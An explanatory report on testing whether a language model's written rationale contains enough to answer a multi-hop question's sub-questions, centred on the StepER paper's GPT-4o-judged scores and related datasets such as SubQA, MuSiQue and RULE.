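# Testing a Model's Rationale by Whether Its Sub-Questions Can Be Answered From It Alone

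## Why a correct answer does not vouch for the explanation

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give an explanation with an answer. This explanation, which researchers call a rationale, may be a series of steps that ends in the answer or a justification given alongside it. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) reviews work on rationales from 2007 to 2022 and attributes their appeal partly to being readable by people without technical training.

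"Rationale" can also refer more narrowly to words picked out of the input. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) calls these extractive rationales and distinguishes them from free-text rationales, which the model composes. A program that classes a film review as negative and highlights "dull" and "overlong" has given an extractive rationale. The test described below concerns only free-text rationales.

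Developers usually grade a model by its final-answer accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly, which leaves its rationale ungraded. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* that a correct answer does not imply that the reasoning written before it was correct. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025) checked the rationale itself in *StepER*. They took the smaller questions that make up a larger one and had another model judge whether the rationale alone contained enough to answer each of them. They called this measure "rationale validity". It takes up less than a page of the paper, which is mainly about training small models.

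### Multi-hop questions and their parts

The test applies to multi-hop questions, which require joining two or more facts to answer. A standard collection is HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which contains about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. One example in the paper asks when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. To answer it, one first has to work out that the singer is Thom Yorke and then look up his birthday. Yang and colleagues call Thom Yorke the bridge entity, meaning the person, place or thing that answers the first part of the question and is needed to ask the second.

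A multi-hop question splits into single-fact questions, called sub-questions. Here they are "Who is the singer and songwriter of Radiohead?" and "When was Thom Yorke born?" Writing the second question in full requires the answer to the first.

Some multi-hop questions have no bridge entity. To answer whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams, one can count either player's teams first and then compare the totals. Yang and colleagues sorted 100 of their harder questions by hand and found that 42 had the chain structure of the Radiohead question. The rest required comparisons or other kinds of inference.

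Lee, Jeon and colleagues took their sub-questions from an earlier study, which was limited to questions with a bridge entity. In that study, *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) split HotpotQA questions in two by a partly automatic procedure and had people check 1,000 of the results. One example is the question of what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film that stars Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. The bridge entity is the film *End of Days*, and the answer is 1999. A question-answering system gave the right year, but when asked which film it was, it named *True Lies*. Tang and colleagues suspect that the system found the year by looking for words near "Guns N Roses" in the source text, in which case it didn't need to identify the film.

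Tang and colleagues put their sub-questions to the question-answering system, which had access to the Wikipedia paragraphs. Lee, Jeon and colleagues used the same sub-questions to test the text that a model had written.

### The college of Comic Book Girl 19

One HotpotQA question, which Lee and colleagues print with two models' responses, will serve as an example throughout. It concerns Danika Lee Massey, a YouTube commentator on comics and films who goes by the name Comic Book Girl 19, and it asks for the European city in which the college that gave her a degree has a location. The reference answer, the one that the dataset's makers recorded as correct, is Lacoste, France. (Lacoste is a village of fewer than 500 people. "City" is the question writer's word.)

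Lee and colleagues trained both small models to imitate the rationales of a much larger model, and both work from Wikipedia passages that a search program fetches. One model, which they call Vanilla-KD, learned only from complete rationales. The other, StepER, also learned from the unfinished rationales at each earlier stage of the search. For this question, one fetched passage included the fact that Massey has a degree from the Savannah College of Art and Design, and another listed the college's locations as Savannah, Atlanta, Hong Kong and Lacoste.

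Paraphrased, Vanilla-KD's rationale is that she received her degree from the Savannah College of Art and Design, which is in Savannah, Georgia, so the answer is Savannah, Georgia. StepER's rationale starts with the same two facts, but adds that the college has other locations in Hong Kong and Lacoste, France, and ends with Lacoste as the answer.

Lee and colleagues give no sub-questions for this example. The two below are new, written on the pattern that Tang and colleagues set:

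1. Which college gave Comic Book Girl 19 her degree? (Savannah College of Art and Design)
2. In which European city does the Savannah College of Art and Design have a location? (Lacoste, France)

The college is the bridge entity. StepER's rationale contains the answers to both sub-questions, while Vanilla-KD's contains the answer to the first and nothing that helps with the second. StepER therefore ranks above Vanilla-KD on the sub-questions, as it does on final-answer accuracy.

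The two measures can disagree. Suppose a third model had written that Comic Book Girl 19 studied art in the south of France, that Lacoste is a well-known place for artists there, and that the answer is therefore Lacoste, France. This model would get the same mark for final-answer accuracy as StepER. But its rationale never names the college, so a reader with only that text could answer neither sub-question. Neither passage supports its claim about where she studied, either.

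StepER's own training data has this kind of gap. Lee and colleagues kept the larger model's rationales whenever the final answer matched the reference answer. They concede that this does not filter out faulty reasoning that happened to reach the correct answer, and they suggest that later work should filter rationales by their steps.

### Four things people mean by a good rationale

People want at least four different things from a rationale, so they can agree that explanations should be good and still disagree about whether a given one is. The Comic Book Girl 19 responses have only some of these things.

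A rationale supports an answer if it contains the information that the answer needs. Under the definition in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for extractive rationales, a rationale should be sufficient for making the prediction. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines sufficiency mathematically for chains of thought, the steps a model writes before its answer. A chain C is sufficient for an answer A if H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains given the chain, is low. The paper estimates this with a different model from the one that wrote the chain, so that the measure reflects the information available to an outside reader.

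Sub-questions test for more than sufficiency in Jia and colleagues' sense. The invented rationale about the south of France is sufficient, since anyone who reads it can predict the answer "Lacoste", but it doesn't support the intermediate fact.

Lee and Hockenmaier call a step grounded if it is factually true according to the material the model received, which includes the question and any retrieved documents. A grounded statement can still be false. The statement in StepER's rationale that the college has a location in Hong Kong matches the retrieved passage, but the college closed that campus in June 2020. Grounded statements can also fail to support the conclusion. Everything in Vanilla-KD's rationale before its conclusion is grounded and true, but none of it identifies a European city.

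A third requirement is that each step follow from the earlier ones. Lee and Hockenmaier report that, in factual tasks, researchers often call a step valid if the earlier steps entail it, or at least do not contradict it. Their example is the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the model's source material gives the year as 1955, the statement is ungrounded. If the model's earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the statement is also invalid, because those steps imply that he died in 1955. Vanilla-KD makes this kind of error in its last step. The answer must be a European city, but the model answers Savannah right after placing Savannah in the United States.

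StepER's last step is better, but it doesn't state that France is in Europe and Hong Kong is not, which one has to know to get from "Hong Kong and Lacoste, France" to "Lacoste". Most people would forgive the omission. Lee and Hockenmaier find that researchers don't agree on how much a rationale may leave unstated, and they treat missing preconditions as a separate issue, which they call coherence.

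The remaining requirement is faithfulness. A rationale is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. Unlike the other requirements, faithfulness cannot be checked by comparing the rationale with the question, the documents or itself. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. It describes a system in which a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, generates a text to accompany the model's decision. People may well find the text convincing, but nothing in this design ties it to how the model decided.

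Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out what a faithful rationale requires. Its steps must affect the answer. If replacing a statement with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, that statement had no effect. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning in the text, not on a factor the text omits, and the rationale must disclose whatever was causally critical. Barez and colleagues add soundness, meaning the ordinary standards of correct reasoning, with the reservation that a model can reason badly and still describe that reasoning faithfully. They do not require a record of every internal computation.

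In the Lacoste example, we would want to know whether StepER would still have answered "Lacoste" if the sentence about the degree had named a college in Ohio. Perhaps the word "European" in the question and the word "France" in a retrieved passage were enough to produce the answer, and StepER included the sentence about the degree only because rationales in the training data tend to open that way. The rationale would look the same whether or not the answer depended on that sentence.

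According to Lee and Hockenmaier, work on reasoning most often uses "faithfulness" to mean consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which amounts to groundedness and validity. From here on, this report uses the term only in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

### What "validity" means in this test

Lee, Jeon and colleagues' name for their measurement is easy to misread. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are, even if some premises are in fact false. Suppose a model wrote that Comic Book Girl 19 has a degree from the Savannah College of Art and Design, that every art college in Georgia has a campus in Paris, and that this college, as an art college in Georgia, therefore has one in Paris. The argument is logically valid, but it fails the sub-question test on the second sub-question, because the answer to that question is not Paris.

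The test also errs in the other direction. Reversing StepER's sentences, so that Lacoste comes first and the degree last, destroys the line of reasoning, but the rationale should do as well as before because both answers are still in the text.

"Rationale validity" therefore mostly measures support and, to a lesser extent, truth. Lee and colleagues gave the judging model the reference answers and asked it to decide whether each sub-question could "be correctly answered using only the given rationale". A false statement counts against the rationale only if it appears in place of a fact that a sub-question needs, so the mention of the closed campus in Hong Kong doesn't affect StepER's result.

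To test a model's rationale, an evaluator splits the multi-hop question into its sub-questions and asks a person or a second model to answer them using only the rationale. The evaluator then counts how many of the answers are correct.

It remains open whether the model used any of that information to reach its own answer. Jia and colleagues make the same distinction: sufficiency shows that the relevant information is present, not that the model relies on it. They call reliance necessity, which holds when changing the chain of thought changes the answer, and they note that it cannot be established from transcripts alone. The sub-question test uses only a transcript and a set of reference answers. Jacovi and Goldberg would object to the reference answers as well. They advise against using human-supplied correct answers in any test of faithfulness, because such answers reflect what people think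 the model ought to do, and a faithful explanation has to be possible for a model's mistakes too.

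## The published test, its scoring rules and its results

Lee and colleagues devised the test to check the training method behind StepER. StepER and Vanilla-KD are Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Both imitate the rationales of a "teacher", a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. The teacher works through a question in at most five rounds. In each round, a search program fetches four passages and the teacher adds a step to its rationale. StepER's training data paired each unfinished rationale with only the passages fetched by then. Vanilla-KD's data contained only the complete rationales, with all the passages.

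Two other systems in the results use IRCoT, an earlier method that needs no training on rationales. The model's instructions include a few worked examples. The model writes a sentence of reasoning, which the search program uses to look for the next passages. IRCoT 70B is the teacher, and IRCoT 8B is the small model without training from the teacher, so it is a baseline for both StepER and Vanilla-KD.

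### What the judge receives

Lee and colleagues used Tang and colleagues' two-part questions, which they call the SubQA dataset. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether someone could answer the sub-questions from the rationale, but GPT-4o did not answer them itself.

The paper's appendix prints the instructions in full. GPT-4o receives each main question with its rationale, both sub-questions, and the reference answers to all three questions. To judge Vanilla-KD on the Comic Book Girl 19 question, GPT-4o would receive the correct college and city along with the rationale that ends in Savannah.

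The grader in the sub-question test would not see the retrieved passages, so it could not check whether the model took a statement from them or made it up. Lee and colleagues do supply the passages in a different assessment of rationales, which uses GPT-4o. In that assessment, GPT-4o gives a 0 or a 1 for how the reasoning starts, how it develops and whether it leads to the answer, and it must mark down incorrect reasoning that happens to end in the correct answer. The sub-question instructions contain no such rule, so the test relies on the sub-questions to catch those cases.

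The request also has no separate place for the model's final answer, although GPT-4o has to assess whether that answer is correct. Presumably the rationale that Lee and colleagues paste in includes its closing line, "So the answer is: Lacoste, France". In questions with a bridge entity, the answer to the second sub-question is normally also the answer to the main question, so the closing line alone could earn half the marks.

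### What the judge decides

GPT-4o first decides how many of the two sub-questions someone could answer correctly from the rationale, scoring 1.0 for both, 0.5 for one and 0.0 for neither. The prompt includes an instruction, partly in capitals, not to use "external knowledge beyond the rationale". This is hard to follow because GPT-4o has just read the correct answers.

GPT-4o's second task is to fill in a list of three verdicts, each "correct" or "wrong". The first is on the model's answer to the main question. The other two are on whether the rationale allows a correct answer to each sub-question, so they should match the score GPT-4o has already given. A score of 0.5, for example, should come with one "correct" and one "wrong".

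This repetition is useful because the list shows which sub-questions failed, which the score alone doesn't. A mismatch between the two would also reveal a careless judgment. But the instructions don't require them to match, and Lee and colleagues don't report how often they did or which one they used to calculate their results. The wording of the second task is also a little confused. GPT-4o is told to compare each answer the model generated with the reference answer, but the model answered only the main question and never saw the sub-questions.

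A more serious problem is that the instructions treat "answerable" and "correctly answerable" as the same thing. Suppose a rationale states that Comic Book Girl 19 has a degree from the Rhode Island School of Design. A reader could answer the first sub-question from it, but the answer would be wrong. The rationale gets no credit for that sub-question, just as if it had not mentioned a college. If it also named the wrong city, it would score zero overall, however clear and complete it was.

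The instructions are inconsistent about whether the sub-answers must be correct. A rationale gets a half mark if one sub-question "can be correctly answered" from it, but a zero if neither "can be answered". Under a literal reading, a rationale that gives two clear but false sub-answers fits none of the three scores. GPT-4o probably gives it a zero, because the general instruction above the scores refers to correct answers.

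A rationale can lose marks because it omits a fact or because it states a false one. The difference matters a good deal to someone who wants to rely on the rationale, since a missing fact leaves them uninformed and a false one misleads them, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to rank models. An evaluator could separate the two cases by checking whether the rationale states an answer to the sub-question, and then whether that answer matches the reference answer.

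### The two scores

Lee and colleagues turn these judgments into two figures. For each main question, let a1 be 1 if the rationale allows a correct answer to the first sub-question and 0 if it doesn't, and let a2 be the same for the second. The first figure, which they call Sub-question Answerability (SQA), is the answerability score:

SQA = the mean, over all main questions, of (a1 + a2) / 2

The second, which they call Reasoning Integrity (RI), is the integrity rate:

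RI = P(a1 = a2 = 1 | the main answer is correct)

RI is the share of the model's correctly answered questions for which the rationale answers both sub-questions. A rationale that answers only one gets no credit. Lee and colleagues report both figures as percentages.

The paper doesn't include GPT-4o's verdicts on the Comic Book Girl 19 responses, but the responses are easy to score by hand. Vanilla-KD's rationale names the college, so a1 = 1. The only location it gives is Savannah, Georgia, so a2 = 0 and the score is 0.5. The list would read "wrong, correct, wrong".

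StepER's rationale names the college and gives Lacoste, France, as one of its locations. a1, a2 and the score are all 1, and all three verdicts are "correct". A very strict judge might not give a 1 for a2, because the rationale doesn't state that France is in Europe and the instructions forbid outside knowledge.

The invented rationale from earlier, which reaches Lacoste by way of art studies in the south of France, scores 0 although its final answer is correct. Now suppose that one model had produced three responses like these to three different questions:

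| Response | Main answer | a1 | a2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like Vanilla-KD's | wrong | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Like StepER's | correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Like the invented one | correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Its final-answer accuracy would be 67%, and its SQA, the mean of the last column, would be 50%. Its RI would also be 50%, because one of the two correct answers has a rationale that covers both sub-questions. The half mark in the first row counts towards SQA but not RI, because the main answer in that row is wrong.

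Very different models can have the same SQA. A model that always establishes the bridge entity but never gets further scores 50%, as does a model that answers both sub-questions in half its rationales and neither in the rest. GPT-4o's lists would distinguish them, but Lee and colleagues publish only the averages.

RI also depends on whether the main answer is correct, and the paper leaves open which of two measures decides this. One is the text matching that defines accuracy in its main results, which counts an answer as correct if the reference answer appears in the model's generated text. The other is GPT-4o's first verdict. The two can differ. If a model answered "Lacoste" without "France", a search for "Lacoste, France" would fail, but GPT-4o would probably accept the answer. If a model listed "Lacoste, France" among the college's locations and then chose Savannah, a search of its whole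 response would succeed, but GPT-4o should mark the answer wrong.

### The results

These are the figures that Lee and colleagues report, in percent:

| Model | Final-answer accuracy | SQA | RI |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepER | 55.70 | 72.00 | 87.90 |
| Vanilla-KD | 50.30 | 62.95 | 81.00 |
| IRCoT 8B | 48.35 | 66.70 | 86.00 |
| IRCoT 70B (the teacher) | 56.76 | 70.35 | 86.00 |

StepER has the highest SQA and the highest RI, and its accuracy is about one point below its teacher's. It beats Vanilla-KD by 5.4 points in accuracy, 9.05 in SQA and 6.9 in RI. Vanilla-KD answers slightly more questions correctly than IRCoT 8B, the same small model without the training, but does worse on both measures of the rationale. On these figures, learning from complete rationales made the small model's own rationales less informative, a result Lee and colleagues don't discuss.

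StepER's RI of 87.90% means that about one in eight of its correct answers came with a rationale that failed at least one sub-question, compared with about one in five for Vanilla-KD.

SQA is lower than RI for every model, mostly because it includes the questions that the model got wrong. One can estimate the average rationale score on those questions. If StepER answered 55.7% of the questions correctly and 87.9% of those rationales earned full marks, those full-mark rationales contribute about 49 points to its SQA of 72. The other correctly answered questions, about 7% of the total, add between 0 and 3.4 points, because each can earn at most half a mark. That leaves roughly 20 to 23 points for the 44% of questions that StepER got wrong, an average score of between 0.44 and 0.52. The same calculation for Vanilla-KD gives 0.35 to 0.45.

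So rationales that end in a wrong answer still tend to contain much of the information the question needs. Many may resemble Vanilla-KD's rationale for the Comic Book Girl 19 question, which identifies the college but leaves out the European city, although averages alone can't confirm that.

#### How many questions?

Lee and colleagues don't state how many questions they used, but it was probably 1,000. All four SQA values are multiples of 0.05, as they would be if 1,000 questions were scored in half points. Tang and colleagues also had people check 1,000 questions. The accuracies of StepER and Vanilla-KD fit 1,000 questions as well, with 557 and 503 correct answers. The two IRCoT accuracies fit 999 questions instead, with 567 and 483 correct, perhaps because one response was missing.

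The RI values are harder to explain. If StepER had 557 correct answers, 489 fully supported ones would give an RI of 87.79% and 490 would give 87.97%, so no whole number gives the reported 87.90%. The reported values for the other three models don't match their counts of correct answers either, unless Lee and colleagues rounded them to whole percentages. The simplest explanation is that RI uses GPT-4o's grading of the main answer rather than the accuracy in the table, though a different set of questions would also explain the mismatch. If so, the estimates above for wrongly answered questions are only approximate.

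### What Lee and colleagues conclude

Lee and colleagues conclude that StepER "generates more valid and coherent rationales for complex questions" and that its rationales consistently contain enough information to answer the sub-questions. They attribute this to the training on each step.

Comparing StepER with Vanilla-KD is a fair way to look for an effect of the training, because the two models share a teacher and a size. The results suggest that StepER's rationales contain more of the needed facts. The test can't support the word "coherent", because GPT-4o judges only whether the facts are present, not whether one step leads to the next. The word "consistently" is also rather strong for an SQA of 72%.

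Some of StepER's lead in SQA may come from retrieving more of the relevant passages rather than from explaining the same passages better. In both models the rationale guides the search, so a better early step can bring in better passages. On a sample of 500 HotpotQA questions, Lee and colleagues found that StepER retrieved 74% of the relevant passages and Vanilla-KD 70%. An evaluator could check by giving both models identical passages and scoring the rationales again. For the Comic Book Girl 19 question, the passages that Lee and colleagues print already included the one that lists Lacoste, so the search was not the problem there.

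### What is missing from the paper

Lee and colleagues report no comparison between GPT-4o's rulings and people's, though the results depend heavily on how strictly the judge reads a rationale. One person might accept "Lacoste, France" as a European city, while another might insist that the rationale say so. Without a comparison, readers can't tell which of them GPT-4o resembles. Having two people score even a hundred rationales would have helped.

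Lee and colleagues also don't report error bars or any other indication of how much the results might vary if they repeated the test. They don't report a control in which GPT-4o judges the same sub-questions without the rationale, either. All scores in that control should be zero, so any marks GPT-4o still gave would have to come from its own knowledge or from the reference answers it was shown.

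The paper first appeared as a preprint on 9 October 2025, and the final version came out the following month at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Both versions have the same results, the same instructions to GPT-4o and the same calculation of RI. In the final version, the definition of RI uses "answerable" instead of "answered" for the sub-questions, which is more accurate because nobody answers them.

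The conference also publishes a form on research practice that authors fill in, the *Responsible NLP Checklist*. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025) answered "no" to its question about human annotators, which confirms that no people scored the rationales. They answered "yes" to a question about descriptive statistics such as error bars, but the section they cite describes the experimental set-up and gives no such statistics. They don't appear to have released any code, so anyone repeating the test has to resolve the open points about RI and the closing line themselves.

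### Later work

Nobody seems to have reused the test yet. Sengupta and Wang (2026), in *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?*, cite the StepER paper only as one of several that train small models on the reasoning of large ones. Citing earlier research, they caution that such training can teach a small model the style of an explanation without its accuracy. The sub-question test is one way to check for this problem, but they evaluate their own method by its final answers.

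Sengupta and Wang's method would suit the test well. A small model guesses an answer, then explains the guess in short factual statements, which serve as search terms for checking it. In one of their examples, the question is which league the footballer Luka Modrić plays in. The model guesses La Liga and explains that Modrić plays for AC Milan and that AC Milan competes in La Liga. The first statement is right, but the second is wrong because AC Milan plays in Serie A. Under Lee and colleagues' rules, this explanation would score 0.5. A grader looking only at the final answer would score it zero, even though Sengupta and Wang point out that the club's name is what a search program needs to find the right league.

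*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also uses sub-questions, but it gives them to the model under test along with source paragraphs, some of which are irrelevant. For later sub-questions, the model receives the answers to the earlier ones and must accept them, even if it would have answered differently. The model must reply with a short answer and no reasoning. This method is closer to what Tang and colleagues did in 2020 than to a test of the model's explanation.

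## Choosing the sub-questions and their reference answers

To run the test, an evaluator needs multi-hop questions, sub-questions for each, and a reference answer to every sub-question. The choice of sub-questions largely determines what the score means, because the score counts only the facts they cover. If someone added a third sub-question to the Comic Book Girl 19 example, asking which continent Lacoste is on, StepER's score would fall from 1 to 2/3 without any change to its rationale.

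### How Tang and colleagues made SubQA

Tang and colleagues built SubQA, the set that Lee and colleagues used, from questions in HotpotQA's development set, which researchers keep out of training. They chose only questions with a bridge entity. A program from DecompRC, an earlier question-answering system, then split each question in two. It had learned where to split from 400 annotated examples. Handwritten rules turned the pieces into two questions, with a blank in the second for the bridge entity. For the Guns N' Roses question, the first piece became "Which movie starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York Police detective?"

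To fill the blank, Tang and colleagues relied on the way HotpotQA's questions come from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. The bridge entity is usually the title of one of the two articles, and three rules pick which:

- If only one title appears in the other article's paragraph, that title is the bridge entity.
- If neither does, perhaps because the paragraph uses a different name, the program picks the title that shares more text with the other paragraph.
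- If both do, it picks the title that is absent from the main question and its answer.

When the rules pick both titles or neither, the program leaves the bridge entity unidentified. In the Comic Book Girl 19 question, the passage about her mentions the Savannah College of Art and Design, but the passage about the college doesn't mention her, so the first rule picks the college.

Finally, an annotator read each main question with its answer, the two paragraphs, and the draft sub-questions and sub-answers. Annotators threw out questions that didn't need two steps or had a wrong reference answer, and they corrected the drafts for the rest, for example by changing "Which movie starring" to "Which movie stars". The finished set has 1,000 questions. Tang and colleagues don't report how many drafts needed correcting, though that number would show how well the automatic part works on its own.

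### Failure rates and the matching rule

Tang and colleagues tested three of the best question-answering systems of the time, DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA, on the questions. Each system could consult ten paragraphs, two of which were relevant. When a system answered a main question correctly, it failed at least one of the sub-questions 49.8% to 60.4% of the time, depending on the system.

Those figures count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly. Tang and colleagues noticed that this rule rejected many good answers, such as "1986 to 2013" where the reference answer was "from 1986 to 2013". They therefore added a looser rule based on F1, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. An answer passes if its F1 is above 0.8, or if its F1 is above 0.6 and one of the two answers contains the other. They print the counts under both rules, from which one can work out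 the failure rates:

| System | Failed a sub-question, exact match | Failed a sub-question, looser match |
|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 60.4% | 48.9% |
| DecompRC | 50.4% | 38.4% |
| CogQA | 49.8% | 38.9% |

So the looser rule lowers every failure rate by 11 or 12 points. It would also accept "Lacoste" for "Lacoste, France", because one contains the other and their F1 is 0.67. But it would reject "SCAD", the college's usual abbreviation, because it shares no words with the full name. One of Tang and colleagues' examples of a partial match, "the company Mondelez International" for "Mondelez International, Inc.", also seems to fail, because neither contains the other and their F1 is below 0.8.

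Judging answers by hand makes a bigger difference. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, hand-judged answers to 676 HotpotQA questions. One of their models, T5, got 70% of the main questions right by exact match and 91% when judged by hand. It got 85% of the sub-answers right when it had the main question right, and 64% when it had the main question wrong. With 15% of the sub-answers wrong, between 15% and 30% of the correctly answered questions had at least one wrong sub-answer, well below any of Tang and colleagues' rates. Some of this gap must come from the easier task, because Xie and colleagues gave their models only the relevant paragraphs.

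Xie and colleagues also suggest that Tang and colleagues' results may reflect poor sub-questions, because a model produced them. This criticism is a little unfair, since people checked and corrected the sub-questions in SubQA, whereas Xie and colleagues generated theirs with a model and filtered them automatically. A better reason for caution is that DecompRC, one of the systems tested, also supplied the program that split the questions, so the wording may have suited it. Any such advantage was small, since CogQA did about as well.

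### What changes when the sub-questions go to a text

These failure rates measure something different from the 12% of StepER's correct answers whose rationales failed a sub-question, so comparing them doesn't show that models have improved. Tang and colleagues tested what a system could find in ten paragraphs, while Lee and colleagues tested whether a finished text contained certain facts. A model could write a rationale that names *End of Days* and still answer "True Lies" when asked about the film separately. It could also identify the film correctly when asked but leave the name out of its rationale.

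In Tang and colleagues' counts under the looser rule, all three systems most often failed by getting the main question and the second sub-question right but the first sub-question wrong. This happened in 16% to 17% of all questions. The second sub-question may not reveal this failure because it names the film, so a system that never identified the film can still find the year. In the rationale test, too, only the first sub-question asks for the bridge entity.

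Another limitation of the second sub-question is that it shares its reference answer with the main question. A rationale that ends with the model's answer will usually pass or fail on both, so half of the answerability score overlaps with final-answer accuracy. The overlap isn't complete, because a strict judge would fail the invented rationale about the south of France on the second sub-question for giving Lacoste without linking it to the college. A lenient judge might pass it. Either way, an evaluator should publish the results for the two sub-questions separately, since the first provides most of the information that accuracy doesn't.

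### Sets with longer chains

The overlap between the sub-answers and the main answer makes up less of the score when there are more sub-questions. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) contains 24,814 answerable questions, each with two, three or four sub-questions. The last sub-answer is still the main answer, but with four sub-questions it makes up only a quarter of the score.

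They also worked in the opposite direction from Tang and colleagues, starting with single-fact questions from five existing datasets. They joined two questions when the answer to one was a named entity that appeared in the other. Crowd workers then wrote one natural question to cover the whole chain, so its sub-questions were already known. One of the longer questions asks when Napoleon occupied a certain city. Identifying the city requires knowing which woman introduced the Louis XVI style at court, who her mother was and where the mother died. The sub-answers are Marie Antoinette, Maria Theresa, Vienna and 1805.

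Trivedi and colleagues also tried to make every step necessary. One HotpotQA question they cite asks for the satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The paragraphs mention only one person who is best known for a satirical novel, so a system can find the title without working out that the author is Kurt Vonnegut. To remove such cases, they hid the earlier answer in each later sub-question and usually dropped the pair if a model could still answer. Only 26.5% of the later sub-questions remained. When they repeated the check on finished questions, 79% passed, so some shortcuts remain. A rationale that skips a step is more informative in a set like this, because the model is less likely to have had a shortcut past that step.

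A newer option is the test set in *Omanic*, by Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), which contains 967 questions with four sub-questions each. Gu and colleagues extended two-step questions from MuSiQue with facts from a database and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the new parts. Ten trained students then spent about 300 hours checking the facts, the arithmetic and the links between steps. The paper calls this expert review, which overstates the students' expertise, but most sets get less checking.

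The questions are hard. With four answer options, the best result was 73.11%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoning step by step, and the same model got 55.43% when it answered directly. On the sub-questions, with earlier answers filled in, it scored between 93% and 96% on the first three steps and 80% on the fourth. Averaged over several models, direct answers to the main question were right only about 60% of the time even when the model had all four sub-questions right. Step-by-step reasoning added 21.9 points in that group, but nothing when the model had three sub-questions wrong. These figures, like Tang and colleagues', measure what models can answer, not what their rationales contain.

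An evaluator needs to remove the mathematical sub-questions from Omanic before using it to test rationales. Every Omanic question includes a mathematical step. For example, one question asks which political party in the home country of the author of *Candida* was founded a certain number of years before 1968. The number is how many three-member committees can be formed from seven people. Anyone can work out that this is 35 without the rationale, so the sub-question reveals little about the rationale.

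### Questions about arguments

Some questions can't be answered by following a chain of facts. For example, a graduate admissions test may require candidates to pick the option that best describes the flaw in an argument. Kawabata and Sugawara (2023) wrote sub-questions for this kind of material in *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*. Their dataset, RULE, has 943 main questions, along with 3,003 sub-questions about why a particular answer option is right or wrong.

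Crowd workers first wrote a one-sentence reason for each option. Other workers then tried to match each reason to its option, which eliminated about a fifth of the 4,800 reasons as too vague. A language model wrote the text of the sub-questions, and the reasons became the answer options. Three people tried each sub-question, and Kawabata and Sugawara normally kept it only if at least two got it right.

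The 2023 models were much better at explaining right options than wrong ones. Their best scores were 90.0% on sub-questions about the right option and 59.1% on those about wrong options, compared with 93.0% and 78.9% for people. The best model answered a main question and all its sub-questions correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% for people.

RULE would suit an evaluator who wants to know whether a rationale deals with the alternatives, and none of its sub-answers simply repeats the main answer. But most rationales defend only the chosen option, and it would be harsh to mark them down for that unless the model had been told to discuss every option. People also miss a fair number of the sub-questions, so the highest score one can expect may be well below 100%.

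### Having a model write them

For questions outside these sets, the easiest method is to ask a language model for sub-questions. Older programs wrote poor ones. Xie and colleagues had people predict whether a system's answer was right after seeing how it answered the sub-questions. With the sub-questions from their main study, people predicted correctly 63.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With those from three automatic splitters, including the one behind SubQA, they were correct only 53% to 58% of the time. One splitter turned a question about the French name for a war into "What is the name the french give to the war?", which nobody can answer without knowing which war.

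Recent models are much better, according to *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*. Given the main question and its paragraphs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 96% of MuSiQue's intermediate steps, GPT-5 recovered 93%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recovered 69%. These percentages depend on how similar two sub-questions must be to count as the same. The average across nine models fell from 91% at the loosest threshold to 50% at the strictest. The ranking of the models changed little when a different program measured similarity.

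Reference answers may need more attention than the sub-questions. When given MuSiQue's sub-questions to answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged an F1 of 0.70 and GPT-5 only 0.47. Differences in wording probably explain part of this, but someone should still check model-written answers against the source passages. The model that writes the sub-questions also shouldn't see the rationales under test, or it may ask only about what they mention.

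### Good rationales that fail

Even a carefully checked set of sub-questions can penalise a sound explanation. One question in MuSiQue is what currency people use in the place where Billy Giles died. Its sub-questions are where he died (Belfast), which part of the UK Belfast is in (Northern Ireland) and what the currency of Northern Ireland is (the pound sterling). Suppose a model writes that Giles died in Belfast, that Belfast is in the United Kingdom, and that the United Kingdom uses the pound sterling. This explanation is correct, but it fails the second sub-question because it never mentions Northern Ireland, and with a strict judge it fails the third as well.

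It is hard to say how often explanations take a different route. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021) presents yes-or-no questions that people split into steps. When two workers split the same 50 questions, they followed the same reasoning in 44. But the standard procedure showed workers the facts that the question's author had in mind, which probably made them agree more. Separately, the researchers answered 100 questions themselves and briefly explained their answers, and 86% of the explanations matched the recorded strategy. If models resemble these researchers, roughly one explanation in seven could lose marks for taking another route. An evaluator can reduce the problem by recording a second set of sub-questions when there is an obvious alternative, and giving the rationale the better of its two scores.

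A rationale may also skip a step because it is too obvious to state. For example, a model might go straight from Belfast to the pound sterling without saying that Belfast is in the United Kingdom, which few British readers would need to be told. Whether to penalize this depends on who the explanation is for. For a general audience, the simplest solution is to drop sub-questions that almost anyone could answer, or merge them with the next step.

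### Sub-questions that give away answers

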